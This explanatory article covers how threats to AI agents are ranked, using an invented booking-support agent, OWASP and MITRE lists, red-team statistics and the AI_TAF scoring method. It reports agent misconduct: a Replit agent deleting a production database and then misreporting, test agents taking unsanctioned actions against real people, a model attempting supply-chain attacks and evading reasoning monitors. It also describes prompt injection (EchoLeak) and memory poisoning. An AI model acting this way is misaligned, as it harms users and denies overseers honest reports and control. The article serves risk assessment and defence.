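# How threats to autonomous AI systems are ranked and how mitigation effort is directed

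## What it means to rank threats to an AI agent

Threat ranking is the part of risk management in which a team decides which potential problems with a system to deal with first. Security engineers have long rated threats to computer networks by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, and the practice now extends to AI agents. An agent, or autonomous AI system, runs on an AI model, plans its own steps, and acts through tools such as databases, email and code, with limited human approval. A company that deploys one soon faces more threats than its engineers can address at once, so it rates each threat and works down from the highest rated.

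Several methods for ranking threats to an AI agent use different arithmetic but share a vocabulary and a sequence of steps. Both are easier to follow with a concrete example of an agent.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software

A language model that answers one question and stops can do only limited damage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model keeps no lasting goal and does not act directly on outside systems. An agent does act on those systems. Its plans, tool calls and memory entries can each change something in the world before any human sees a final answer, and a minor early error can grow into a high-impact action.

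Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so a false note saved in March can still distort answers in June. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini. The attacker delivers text designed to be saved in the system's long-term memory, and weeks later Gemini still gives wrong answers because of it.

Much of the text an agent reads while working comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the document as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. The standard example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker emails a company,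 and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. The thread contains a hidden instruction to send out the full conversation and earlier attachments, and Copilot follows it. The employee has made no mistake, and Copilot has used only the employee's own permissions. In a chatbot with no tools, the same instruction might only have produced a misleading summary.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent made by Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. Engineers can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to a line of code, but an agent chooses its own steps and may act differently the next time it gets the same request.

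How much of this applies depends on how autonomous the agent is. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy, from a system with fixed responses (level 0, "minimal risk") to one that plans, acts and learns continuously (level 4, "very high risk"). The scale is a sensible first way to sort systems, but it doesn't help rank the threats within one system because it gives the whole agent a single risk label.

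### A support agent and its four threats

Take an invented support agent at a company that sells bookings. It reads customer email, queries and edits the booking database, sends replies, and keeps a long-term memory of customers and past problems. On the scale from Lazer and colleagues it would sit at about level 3, since it plans and acts with little oversight. Four threats worry its owners:

- T1: an instruction hidden in an email causes the agent to leak customer records.
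- T2: someone plants a false entry in the agent's memory (say, that the company refunds every late cancellation), and the entry skews later answers.
- T3: with no attacker involved, the agent runs a faulty bulk update and corrupts bookings.
- T4: the logs are incomplete, so nobody can trace what the agent did or why.

A threat here is an event or course of events, with or without an attacker, that could cause harm through or to the agent. This definition is deliberately broad and has good precedent. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012 for federal information systems, counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats alongside hostile attack. In its example, a server might go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault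 or a power failure. On that view, T3 belongs on the list as much as T1 does.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. For T1, it is the path from a stranger's email to a model that can both look up records and send mail. The same path also enables T2, so fixing it may reduce both threats. This overlap is one reason NIST advises against pairing each threat with a single vulnerability.

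T4 fits these definitions awkwardly because a gap in the logs is, strictly, a vulnerability. The event happens when a customer disputes a change and there is no record of it. T4 can stay on the threat list as long as the team rates that event and not the gap. Missing logs also make T3 worse, because a corrupted booking is harder to repair when nobody can see what the agent changed.

Likelihood is how probable a threat is over a stated period or number of uses. Without that limit, "likely" means very little, because almost anything is likely eventually. NIST splits the estimate into the chance that the event starts and the chance that it does harm once it has started. In T1, a public mailbox may well receive injected instructions within a year, but the company is harmed only if the agent follows one and records leave the company.

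Impact, or severity, is how much harm follows if the threat succeeds. NIST counts harm to anyone with a stake in the outcome, so the impact of T1 includes harm to the customers whose records leak as well as to the company. Risk combines likelihood and impact, either as one value or as separate values for different kinds of harm.

One way to rate a threat's impact is by the trustworthiness attributes it damages, such as reliability, security, privacy or accountability. Trustworthiness is how much trust a system merits, which can be more or less than the trust people place in it. For example, T2 damages the support agent's reliability while its customers still believe every answer. A newspaper story about another company's agent could frighten the same customers away even though this agent hadn't changed.

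Trusting an agent too much can cause harm. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. Qi and colleagues add that explanations meant to make an agent easier to audit can increase over-trust when they do not reflect what the agent did. Surveys of user confidence are therefore a poor guide to a threat's impact.

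A control, or mitigation, is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a threat. For example, requiring human approval before bulk edits would make T3 less likely, and a tested backup would reduce its impact. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* lists three definitions. Two refer to the risk that remains after security measures or controls, while the third refers to the risk that remains after "risk responses", a broader term that includes insuring against a risk or accepting it.

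### Where threat lists come from

Most teams start from an existing list of threats. The best-known list for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP published it in December 2025. Its entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology vendors contributed to the list, and a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it.

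In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), insist that these risks are not theoretical. They support six of the ten entries with a named incident or exploit, such as EchoLeak or the Replit deletion. Their announcement describes the other four, which include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, without naming a case. A team that borrows the list should still consider those four, but it should know that the evidence behind the list is uneven.

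OWASP's sister list, which covers applications built on language models in general, relies more on incident data. For the edition announced in September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked expert judgement against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, reports that expert judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on "excessive agency", the risk that comes from giving a model real tools and permissions. That risk is now third on the list. But a ranking across a whole industry is weak evidence about one company's support agent. For example, memory poisoning (T2) poses little risk to an agent with no long-term memory, whatever its rank on a public list.

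MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, records the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of work, much of which concerned agents and language models. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which gives a team a first hint about how likely an attack is. MITRE (2026) has also used the catalogue to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to find the "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely, which are natural places for a control.

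Both catalogues leave gaps when compared with the support agent's threats. T1 matches OWASP's goal hijack and T2 its memory poisoning. T3 loosely resembles the Replit case, which OWASP files under rogue agents, but T3 is an accident, and a catalogue of attacker techniques is the wrong place to look for one. T4 matches none of OWASP's ten entries, though Sotiropoulos's slides mention logging as advice about detection. NIST warns that the starting point of an assessment can bias it, so that some risks never reach the list. The remedy is a second pass that starts with what the company must not lose. For a booking company, that is correct bookings and the ability to explain a change to a customer, which lead quickly to T3 and T4.

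### The steps that every method shares

With a list in hand, the work goes as follows.

1. List the threats, each as an event with a consequence.
2. Rate each one for likelihood and impact, and write down the reason for each rating.
3. Combine the ratings into one level or score per threat.
4. Put the threats in order.
5. Choose controls, with an eye on what each costs and how much it would help.
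6. Rate the threats again with the controls in place.

NIST places the same work within a longer cycle of framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. Framing comes first and covers decisions that no formula can make, such as how much risk the organisation will tolerate and which trade-offs it accepts. The methods differ mainly at the third step, where some common tools, including risk matrices, can rank threats in the wrong order.

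The sixth step is worth doing even under pressure, because attackers respond to controls and controls have side effects. Attackers may wait, pick an easier target, bring more resources or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. If the company filters hidden instructions out of email text, an attacker may try an attachment. As for side effects, the approval step meant to reduce the risk from T3 depends on staff reading what they approve, and some of them will stop reading after a few hundred harmless updates.

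### What a rating from 1 to 5 means

Suppose the support agent's owners rate each threat's likelihood over the coming year on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (almost certain). The numbers are illustrative and not based on data.

| Threat | Attacker needed? | Likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: injected instruction leaks records | Yes | 4 | Anyone can email the agent, at almost no cost |
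| T2: planted memory entry skews answers | Yes | 3 | The entry must get into memory and then come up again later |
| T3: faulty bulk update corrupts bookings | No | 3 | Bulk updates are routine, and one bad one is enough |
| T4: incomplete logs leave actions untraceable | No | 5 | The gaps already exist, and someone will need the missing record |

These ratings form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the threats but not the distance between them. They rank T4 as more likely than T1, and T1 as more likely than T2 or T3. T1's rating of 4 is a third more than T2's rating of 3, but that doesn't mean T1 is a third more likely. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. Probability also has a true zero, so probabilities can show that one threat is twice as likely as another, which these ratings cannot.

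The difference affects decisions. Suppose two controls have the same price, and one would lower T1 from 4 to 3 while the other would lower T2 from 3 to 2. If the owners took the five ratings to mean yearly probabilities of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent, the first control lowers the probability of T1 by 30 percentage points, and the second lowers the probability of T2 by 15. If they meant 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, each control lowers the probability by 20 points. Both sets of probabilities fit the order of the ratings, and nothing in the table favours either.

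NIST distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Qualitative assessments use words such as "low" and "high". Quantitative assessments use numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as probabilities and sums of money. Semi-quantitative assessments use numbers that have meaning only within the assessment, as those on a scale from 1 to 5 usually do. For qualitative and semi-quantitative assessments, NIST asks for a clear definition or a meaningful example of each level, because otherwise different experts can rate the same threat very differently.

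## Estimating how likely a threat is

The support agent's owners rated the likelihood of T1 at 4 because anyone can email the agent. That is a good reason to expect attempts, but it doesn't show how many would work. Better evidence can come from attack tests, tests of how an agent behaves when nobody attacks it, records of past incidents, and expert judgement. The owners want the probability of harm to their company over the coming year, and none of these sources provides it.

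### Attack tests

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. It usually reports a success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim. NIST splits likelihood into two parts, and a success rate covers only the second, the chance that an event does harm once it has started.

An early study shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's effort. In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested prompt injection against agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated work settings from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each trial the agent had a legitimate task and came across a hidden instruction to do something else. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing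 attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. The best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks that the red team had not used during development.

The agent was the same in both cases. The 11 percent reflects this model version's much better resistance to known attacks than its predecessor's, but it is a poor predictor of what happens once an attacker has studied the agent. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company.

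An average rate can mislead too. CAISI looked separately at five harmful tasks, whose success rates averaged 57 percent. The agent could often be made to run a malicious script, but an elaborate task that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom succeeded much less often. For T1, the owners need the rate for leaking customer records. An average that also counts harmless emails to strangers would be of little use to them.

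Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer models are also vulnerable. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. A company that switches to a less resistant model may therefore face attacks that people have already developed against a more resistant one.

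*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents used real tools on artificial inboxes, web pages and accounts, and any damage carried over to later steps. Harm could start with the user, outside content, a compromised tool, contaminated memory or the agent's own mistakes. The risk differed sharply between these starting points, and the most damaging attacks worked through stored data or long chains of steps. An agent's good result on injected emails (T1) is therefore weak evidence that it will resist planted memories (T2).

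T2 needs two success rates, one for getting the false entry into memory and one for the entry then skewing an answer. Li and colleagues allow for both by treating contaminated memory as the attacker's goal in some tests and as the starting point in others. They also found that agents often reached a safe outcome without recognising the attack. A rate that counts only outcomes scores those agents as fully safe, though they may have been lucky.

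### From one attempt to a year of attempts

Attackers can try more than once. Call the probability that one attempt succeeds *p*, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

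If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The average is one success per 100 attempts, but some sets of 100 contain two or three and others none.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
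| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the owners' red team finds that 1 percent of injected emails cause a leak, and the mailbox receives 100 such emails a year. The yearly probability of T1 is then 63 percent, which supports the rating of 4 under both earlier readings of the scale (50 or 70 percent). With only ten injected emails a year, the probability drops to 10 percent and a 4 is too high. So the owners also need to know how many injected emails arrive, which a red team cannot tell them. Their mail filter's logs would give them a partial count, which leaves out any attacks the filter didn't detect.

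The formula also shows that a test with no successful attacks only limits how high the success rate could be. If the true rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A team that sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is much lower. As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a success rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. The Gray Swan contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, and with that many, even a success rate of 1 in 5,000 would produce at least one success 98 percent of the time. The finding that every model was successfully attacked at least once is thus compatible with very different levels of security.

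Repeated attempts at the same attack are often not independent. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100 percent. The agent probably gave in to some of the tasks nearly every time and consistently resisted others. For example, the average would be exactly 80 percent if four attacks each succeeded at least once in 25 attempts and the fifth never did.

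In the extreme case where 1 percent of attack wordings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who sends one wording 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, while an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 percent chance. Attackers who improve after each failure also do better than the formula predicts, and a company that spots the first attempt and blocks the sender does better than its test results suggest.

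### Tests of the agent's own conduct

T3, the faulty bulk update, has no attacker, so the owners need to know how often the agent goes wrong by itself. Some tests measure this by giving an agent a task and recording what else it does, though the most striking recent result came about by accident.

In July 2026 AISI was testing whether seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous use. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

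Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 4.5 to 14 percent. (If AISI repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent, when in fact one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

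The 8 percent figure also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

None of these figures is a rate for agents in ordinary use. The tests gave agents open internet access and left out filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A booking agent with its filters on, no open internet access and tasks it can complete should misbehave less often, but nobody knows by how much. It will also run far more than 122 times. If it handled 100,000 tasks a year with one serious lapse per 10,000, it would still have about ten serious lapses a year.

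AISI's next result came from a test run entirely in simulation. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.)

However, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, which draws on the company's own tests, describes the model as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

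Both results can be right, because AISI looked at one kind of misconduct while OpenAI summarized all its alignment evaluations, and a model can improve overall while getting worse in one respect. Neither result shows how often a booking agent would overstep in ordinary work, and OpenAI sells the model it evaluated. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to, so recorded violations could have fallen partly because monitors missed more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

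For T3, the owners can run the agent on a copy of the booking database and measure its failure rate, which is better than borrowing a rate from another system. Suppose it makes two faulty updates in 500, a rate of 0.4 percent. At one bulk update a week, that gives a 19 percent chance of at least one faulty update in a year. But with only two failures, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 percent, so the yearly chance could be from about 6 to 53 percent. More test updates would easily narrow that range, provided they include the awkward requests that real customers make.

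### Incident records

Records of past incidents are useful because they cover real systems in real use. Their main weakness is that public databases rarely record how many systems were running or how many attacks failed, so the rate of incidents is hard to calculate. Twelve recorded leaks from support agents would suggest a much higher risk if 100 companies used such agents than if a million did.

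It isn't always clear what to count, either. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists AISI's test as a single incident, but AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs, so the same event could go into a likelihood estimate as 1, 10 or 19. Some collections also mix actual harm with possible harm. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a monitor that draws on news coverage, is based on an article that describes no actual harm, according to the entry's AI-generated explanation. A database built from news coverage will also contain more incidents involving famous models and fewer involving booking companies.

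A very large denominator can be as misleading as a missing one. Anthropic searched its records after discovering that Claude had caused four security incidents during evaluations. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Dividing four by 9.2 million gives a rate of less than one in two million, but this means very little because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The useful denominator is the number of runs affected by that error, which must be far smaller.

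Under-reporting affects some threats more than others. A company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may prefer not to disclose those. T4 is an extreme case because a company with incomplete logs may never learn that its agent caused a problem. Poor logging therefore hides the incidents that would show how much harm it does.

The owners can calculate a rate from their own records because they know the total number of booking changes. They could pick 100 past changes at random and try to trace each one. If they cannot trace eight of them, and customers dispute 30 changes a year, the formula gives a 92 percent chance that at least one disputed change will be untraceable. This would support the rating of 5 for T4, as long as disputed changes are no easier to trace than the rest.

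### Expert judgement

Where tests and records are insufficient, teams ask experts. For its 2026 list of the top risks to language-model applications, the OWASP GenAI Security Project combined a vote among practitioners with data from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Its announcement did not give the weights, but two security companies that quote the list, ReversingLabs and Invicti (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026), report that the vote counted for three quarters and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners' judgement.

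The most useful differences between the vote and the incident data concerned two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation, where a model gives a convincing wrong answer, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, and it rose only from ninth to seventh.

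Strong defences are a plausible explanation for the low counts of prompt injection. If that is the cause, a company with weak defences should expect to do worse than the record suggests. But the way incidents are classified could be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues object to lists that mix how an attack gets in with the harm it causes, and OWASP's list includes both prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. An injected email that leaks customer records fits both categories. If a classifier files such cases under disclosure, injection will look rarer than it is.

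The reported weights don't fully explain the final order either. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes disclosure as the one entry on which vote and data fully agree. If both ranked it second, its average would be 2, which would put it first, but prompt injection tops the final list. OWASP must have weighted something finer than ranks, such as vote shares, or allowed for the effect of defences separately. In any case, practitioners were voting on what matters most, which mixes likelihood with impact, so a place on the list cannot serve as a likelihood rating.

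A survey led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked about likelihood more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Its three rounds took place in late 2025, according to Noetel (2026), who presented the study for MIT. The panel came from 37 countries, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists academics, government safety researchers and risk managers from large companies among the panel's members. People who work on AI risk may well be more worried about it than their colleagues are, though they also know more about it.

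For each risk, each expert split 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. The experts had to assume that organisations and governments would carry on as they do now. This format is better than asking how likely a risk is, because it ties each probability to an amount of harm and avoids words like "likely", which people read in different ways. The owners could use the same format for T1, with levels from no leak to a leak of every record.

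In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The paper's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. Some experts may believe that, but more likely the risks overlap heavily, so that one disaster would count under several of them, or the experts judged each risk without working out the combined probability.

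The averages also hide disagreement. A chart from MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, shows the mean number of points for each level of harm. A mean of 10 percent could come from ten experts who all say 10, or from nine who say 1 and one who says 91. In the second case the typical expert sees a small risk, and it is worth finding out what the tenth knows. A small company can ask three or four people for separate estimates with reasons, and look at the gaps before averaging. It should not use the survey's percentages, because they describe harm to whole societies.

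### When the model changes

All of these estimates go out of date, and those for agents do so quickly because the underlying model can change even when the rest of the system doesn't. In AISI's simulated test, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, but in OpenAI's evaluations, it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. Upgrading an agent may therefore make some threats more likely and others less likely.

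Old tests can also create false confidence about a new model. Developers train models to resist known attacks, so tests using last year's attacks may show a steep improvement that a determined attacker could undo, as in the jump from 11 to 81 percent. After a change of model, the owners should repeat the old tests to catch anything that got worse, then have someone look for new attacks.

Other changes can make a rating out of date. The table below lists what the support agent's owners could measure for each threat, what the result would leave out, and what should prompt them to measure again.

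| Threat | What to measure | What it leaves out | Measure again after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | Share of injected emails that cause a leak | Number of injected emails per year | Model, mail filter or tools |
| T2: planted memory | Share of false entries that get stored, and share of stored ones that skew an answer | How often someone tries to plant an entry | Model or memory rules |
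| T3: faulty bulk update | Share of faulty updates on a copy of the database | Unusual requests missing from the test | Model, database or permissions |
| T4: untraceable actions | Share of past changes that staff cannot trace | Number of disputes per year | Logging or tools |

A rating should include its date, the exact model version, and the filters and permissions in force at the time. If the provider offers fixed versions, the owners can stay on one until they finish testing the next. If the provider updates the model without notice, T1's rating of 4 may describe an agent the company no longer runs.

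## Rating impact by trustworthiness attribute

The support agent's owners rated T4, the incomplete logs, as the most likely of their four threats. A likely threat can still be a minor one, so they also need to rate impact.

A single rating for business impact is the quickest method, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. If T1 and T3 both get a 4 out of 5, the rating doesn't show that T1 exposes customers' private details while T3 gives them wrong bookings, or that different controls would help with each. A single rating can also miss harm that costs the company nothing at first. If the agent granted late refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English, other customers would lose money unfairly, but the company would lose nothing until somebody noticed.

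Security engineers use a more detailed scheme, asking whether an incident damages confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) or availability (the system stays usable). *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on AI systems in these terms but lists bias, unfair decisions and lack of transparency separately, as social threats. T1 is clearly a loss of confidentiality, and T2 and T3 are losses of integrity. The unfair refunds fit none of the three, since no secret leaked, no record changed without permission and the system never went down. T4 fits badly. An assessor could call a missing log entry a loss of integrity, but would probably rate the log as a minor file and overlook the customer who disputes a change and gets no answer.

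NIST's recent plans for handling AI incidents similarly go beyond security. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, they cover harm that a technically secure system can cause through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions, which fairly describes T3. NIST also plans to examine how logging should change so that investigators can reconstruct what an AI system did.

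### The NIST and EU lists

A broader list of attributes makes such harms harder to miss. The best-known list is in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023, which names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Senior and Taylor (2025), in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, summarise that a system must be valid and reliable to be trustworthy, and that accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics.

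The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including a risk management system under Article 9. *AI_TAF* (Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues, 2025) traces the EU's trustworthiness principles to Articles 10 to 15 of the Act, though the principles and the articles match only roughly.

| NIST characteristic | Closest AI Act requirement | Example of damage at the booking company |
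|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | A bulk update corrupts bookings |
| Safe | Risk management (Article 9) | A traveller arrives to find no wheelchair waiting |
| Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity and robustness (Article 15) | A stranger's email takes control of the agent |
| Accountable and transparent | Technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency (Articles 11 to 13) | Nobody can trace a disputed change |
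| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency (Article 13), in part | Staff cannot tell why the agent refused a refund |
| Privacy-enhanced | None of these articles; other EU law, mainly the GDPR | Customer records leak |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Data governance (Article 10), in part | Refunds depend on how well a customer writes English |

One EU requirement, human oversight (Article 14), has no counterpart among NIST's seven because NIST lists properties a system should have, while the AI Act mostly lists duties of the people responsible for it. NIST's list is easier to use for rating impact, because a threat can damage a property directly. The EU list is still a useful check. Record-keeping has its own article, so an assessor who works through the Act will quickly find T4's gap.

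Other lists of trustworthiness characteristics are longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses eleven. NIST uses seven, which Senior and Taylor say are broader but fit within ENISA's eleven.

NIST's framework may change, so a team that rates impact by NIST's characteristics should record which version it used. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, was preparing "targeted modifications" to align the framework with the Trump administration's AI policy. The American Bankers Association and other industry groups asked officials to keep its core structure, in which companies have invested. That same month, a partnership led by the US Treasury announced a version for financial services that adds 230 controls to the core structure, according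 to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

### AI_TAF

A list of attributes doesn't tell anyone how to turn damage into a rating. AI_TAF, short for AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework, is a full scheme for doing so. It has six phases:

1. Describe the system, its parts, its existing controls, how critical it is and which team is responsible for each part.
2. Rate how often each threat occurs (T), from 1 for once in ten years to 5 for twice a year.
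3. Rate the threat's impact (I) on each relevant attribute from 1 to 5, and take the average.
4. Rate vulnerability (V) by the share of available controls that are missing, from 1 when most are in place to 5 when none are.
5. Calculate the risk.
6. Choose further controls, including training for the team.

The calculation in the fifth phase is:

R = T × V × I

The risk score runs from 1 to 125. Scores up to 24 are low, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high, and above 75 very high. Seralidou and colleagues stress that the score only ranks risks, so a score of 80 does not mean a probability of 80 percent.

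The impact scale is poorly suited to rating threats like T4. Level 5 requires severe effects on all the attributes, and level 4 requires substantial effects on most of them. A threat that severely damages accountability but affects no other attribute cannot reach either level, however much the company depends on being able to explain itself.

The system's criticality changes the scales for T and V and is not a separate factor in the formula. A threat that occurs twice in ten years gets a T of 2 for an ordinary system but can get a 5 for a very highly critical one. Likewise, a system with most of its controls in place might normally get a V of 2, but a very highly critical one could get a 5. With an impact of 3, the score then rises from 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, which is low, to 5 × 5 × 3 = 75, which is high. Treating a hospital's system more cautiously than a shop's makes sense, but with this method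 T no longer shows how often the threat occurs, and the higher stakes may already have raised the impact rating.

The assessor then adjusts the risk level for the team's maturity. A questionnaire covers eight topics, such as ethics, resilience and technical skill, and rates the team's maturity as low, medium, substantial, high or very high. A rating of medium or better lowers the risk by one level, and a rating of low raises it by one. The threshold is generous, since even a medium team, which the paper describes as having "significant gaps", gets the reduction.

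Organisations with good intelligence about their attackers can make a second adjustment, which compares the attackers' sophistication rating with the team's maturity rating. The risk goes up one level if the attackers' rating is higher, goes down one level if it is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal.

The paper applies this method to a small online shop's customer-support chatbot. The shop cares about two attributes, robustness and fairness. Its one administrator has high maturity, and its known attackers have very high sophistication. Management will treat very high risks now, postpone high ones until next year and accept the rest. The table below shows the published results next to a recalculation from the ratings in the paper's earlier phases.

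| Threat to the chatbot | T, V, I | Published score and final level | Recalculated score and final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5, 5, 5 | 125, very high | 125, very high |
| Poisoned training data | 5, 3, 4 | 80, very high | 60, very high |
| Inputs crafted to evade filters | 4, 5, 2 | 24, medium | 40, high |
| Copying the model through repeated queries | 2, 4, 4 | 32, very high | 32, high |
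| Recovering private training data | 1, 4, 4 | 16, medium | 16, medium |
| Bias inherited from training data | 1, 5, 4 | 20, medium | 20, medium |
| Overloading with requests | 2, 5, 3 | 30, substantial | 30, high |

The published summary contains several errors. It uses a vulnerability rating of 4 for poisoned data and 3 for evasion, but the ratings from the earlier phase were 3 and 5. It labels the score of 32 for copying the model as very high, although 32 is in the medium band. It rates overloading "substantial", which is not one of the four risk levels. Correcting these errors changes the shop's decision on three of the seven threats. Copying the model moves from this year's work to next year's, and evasion and overloading move from accepted to next year's work.

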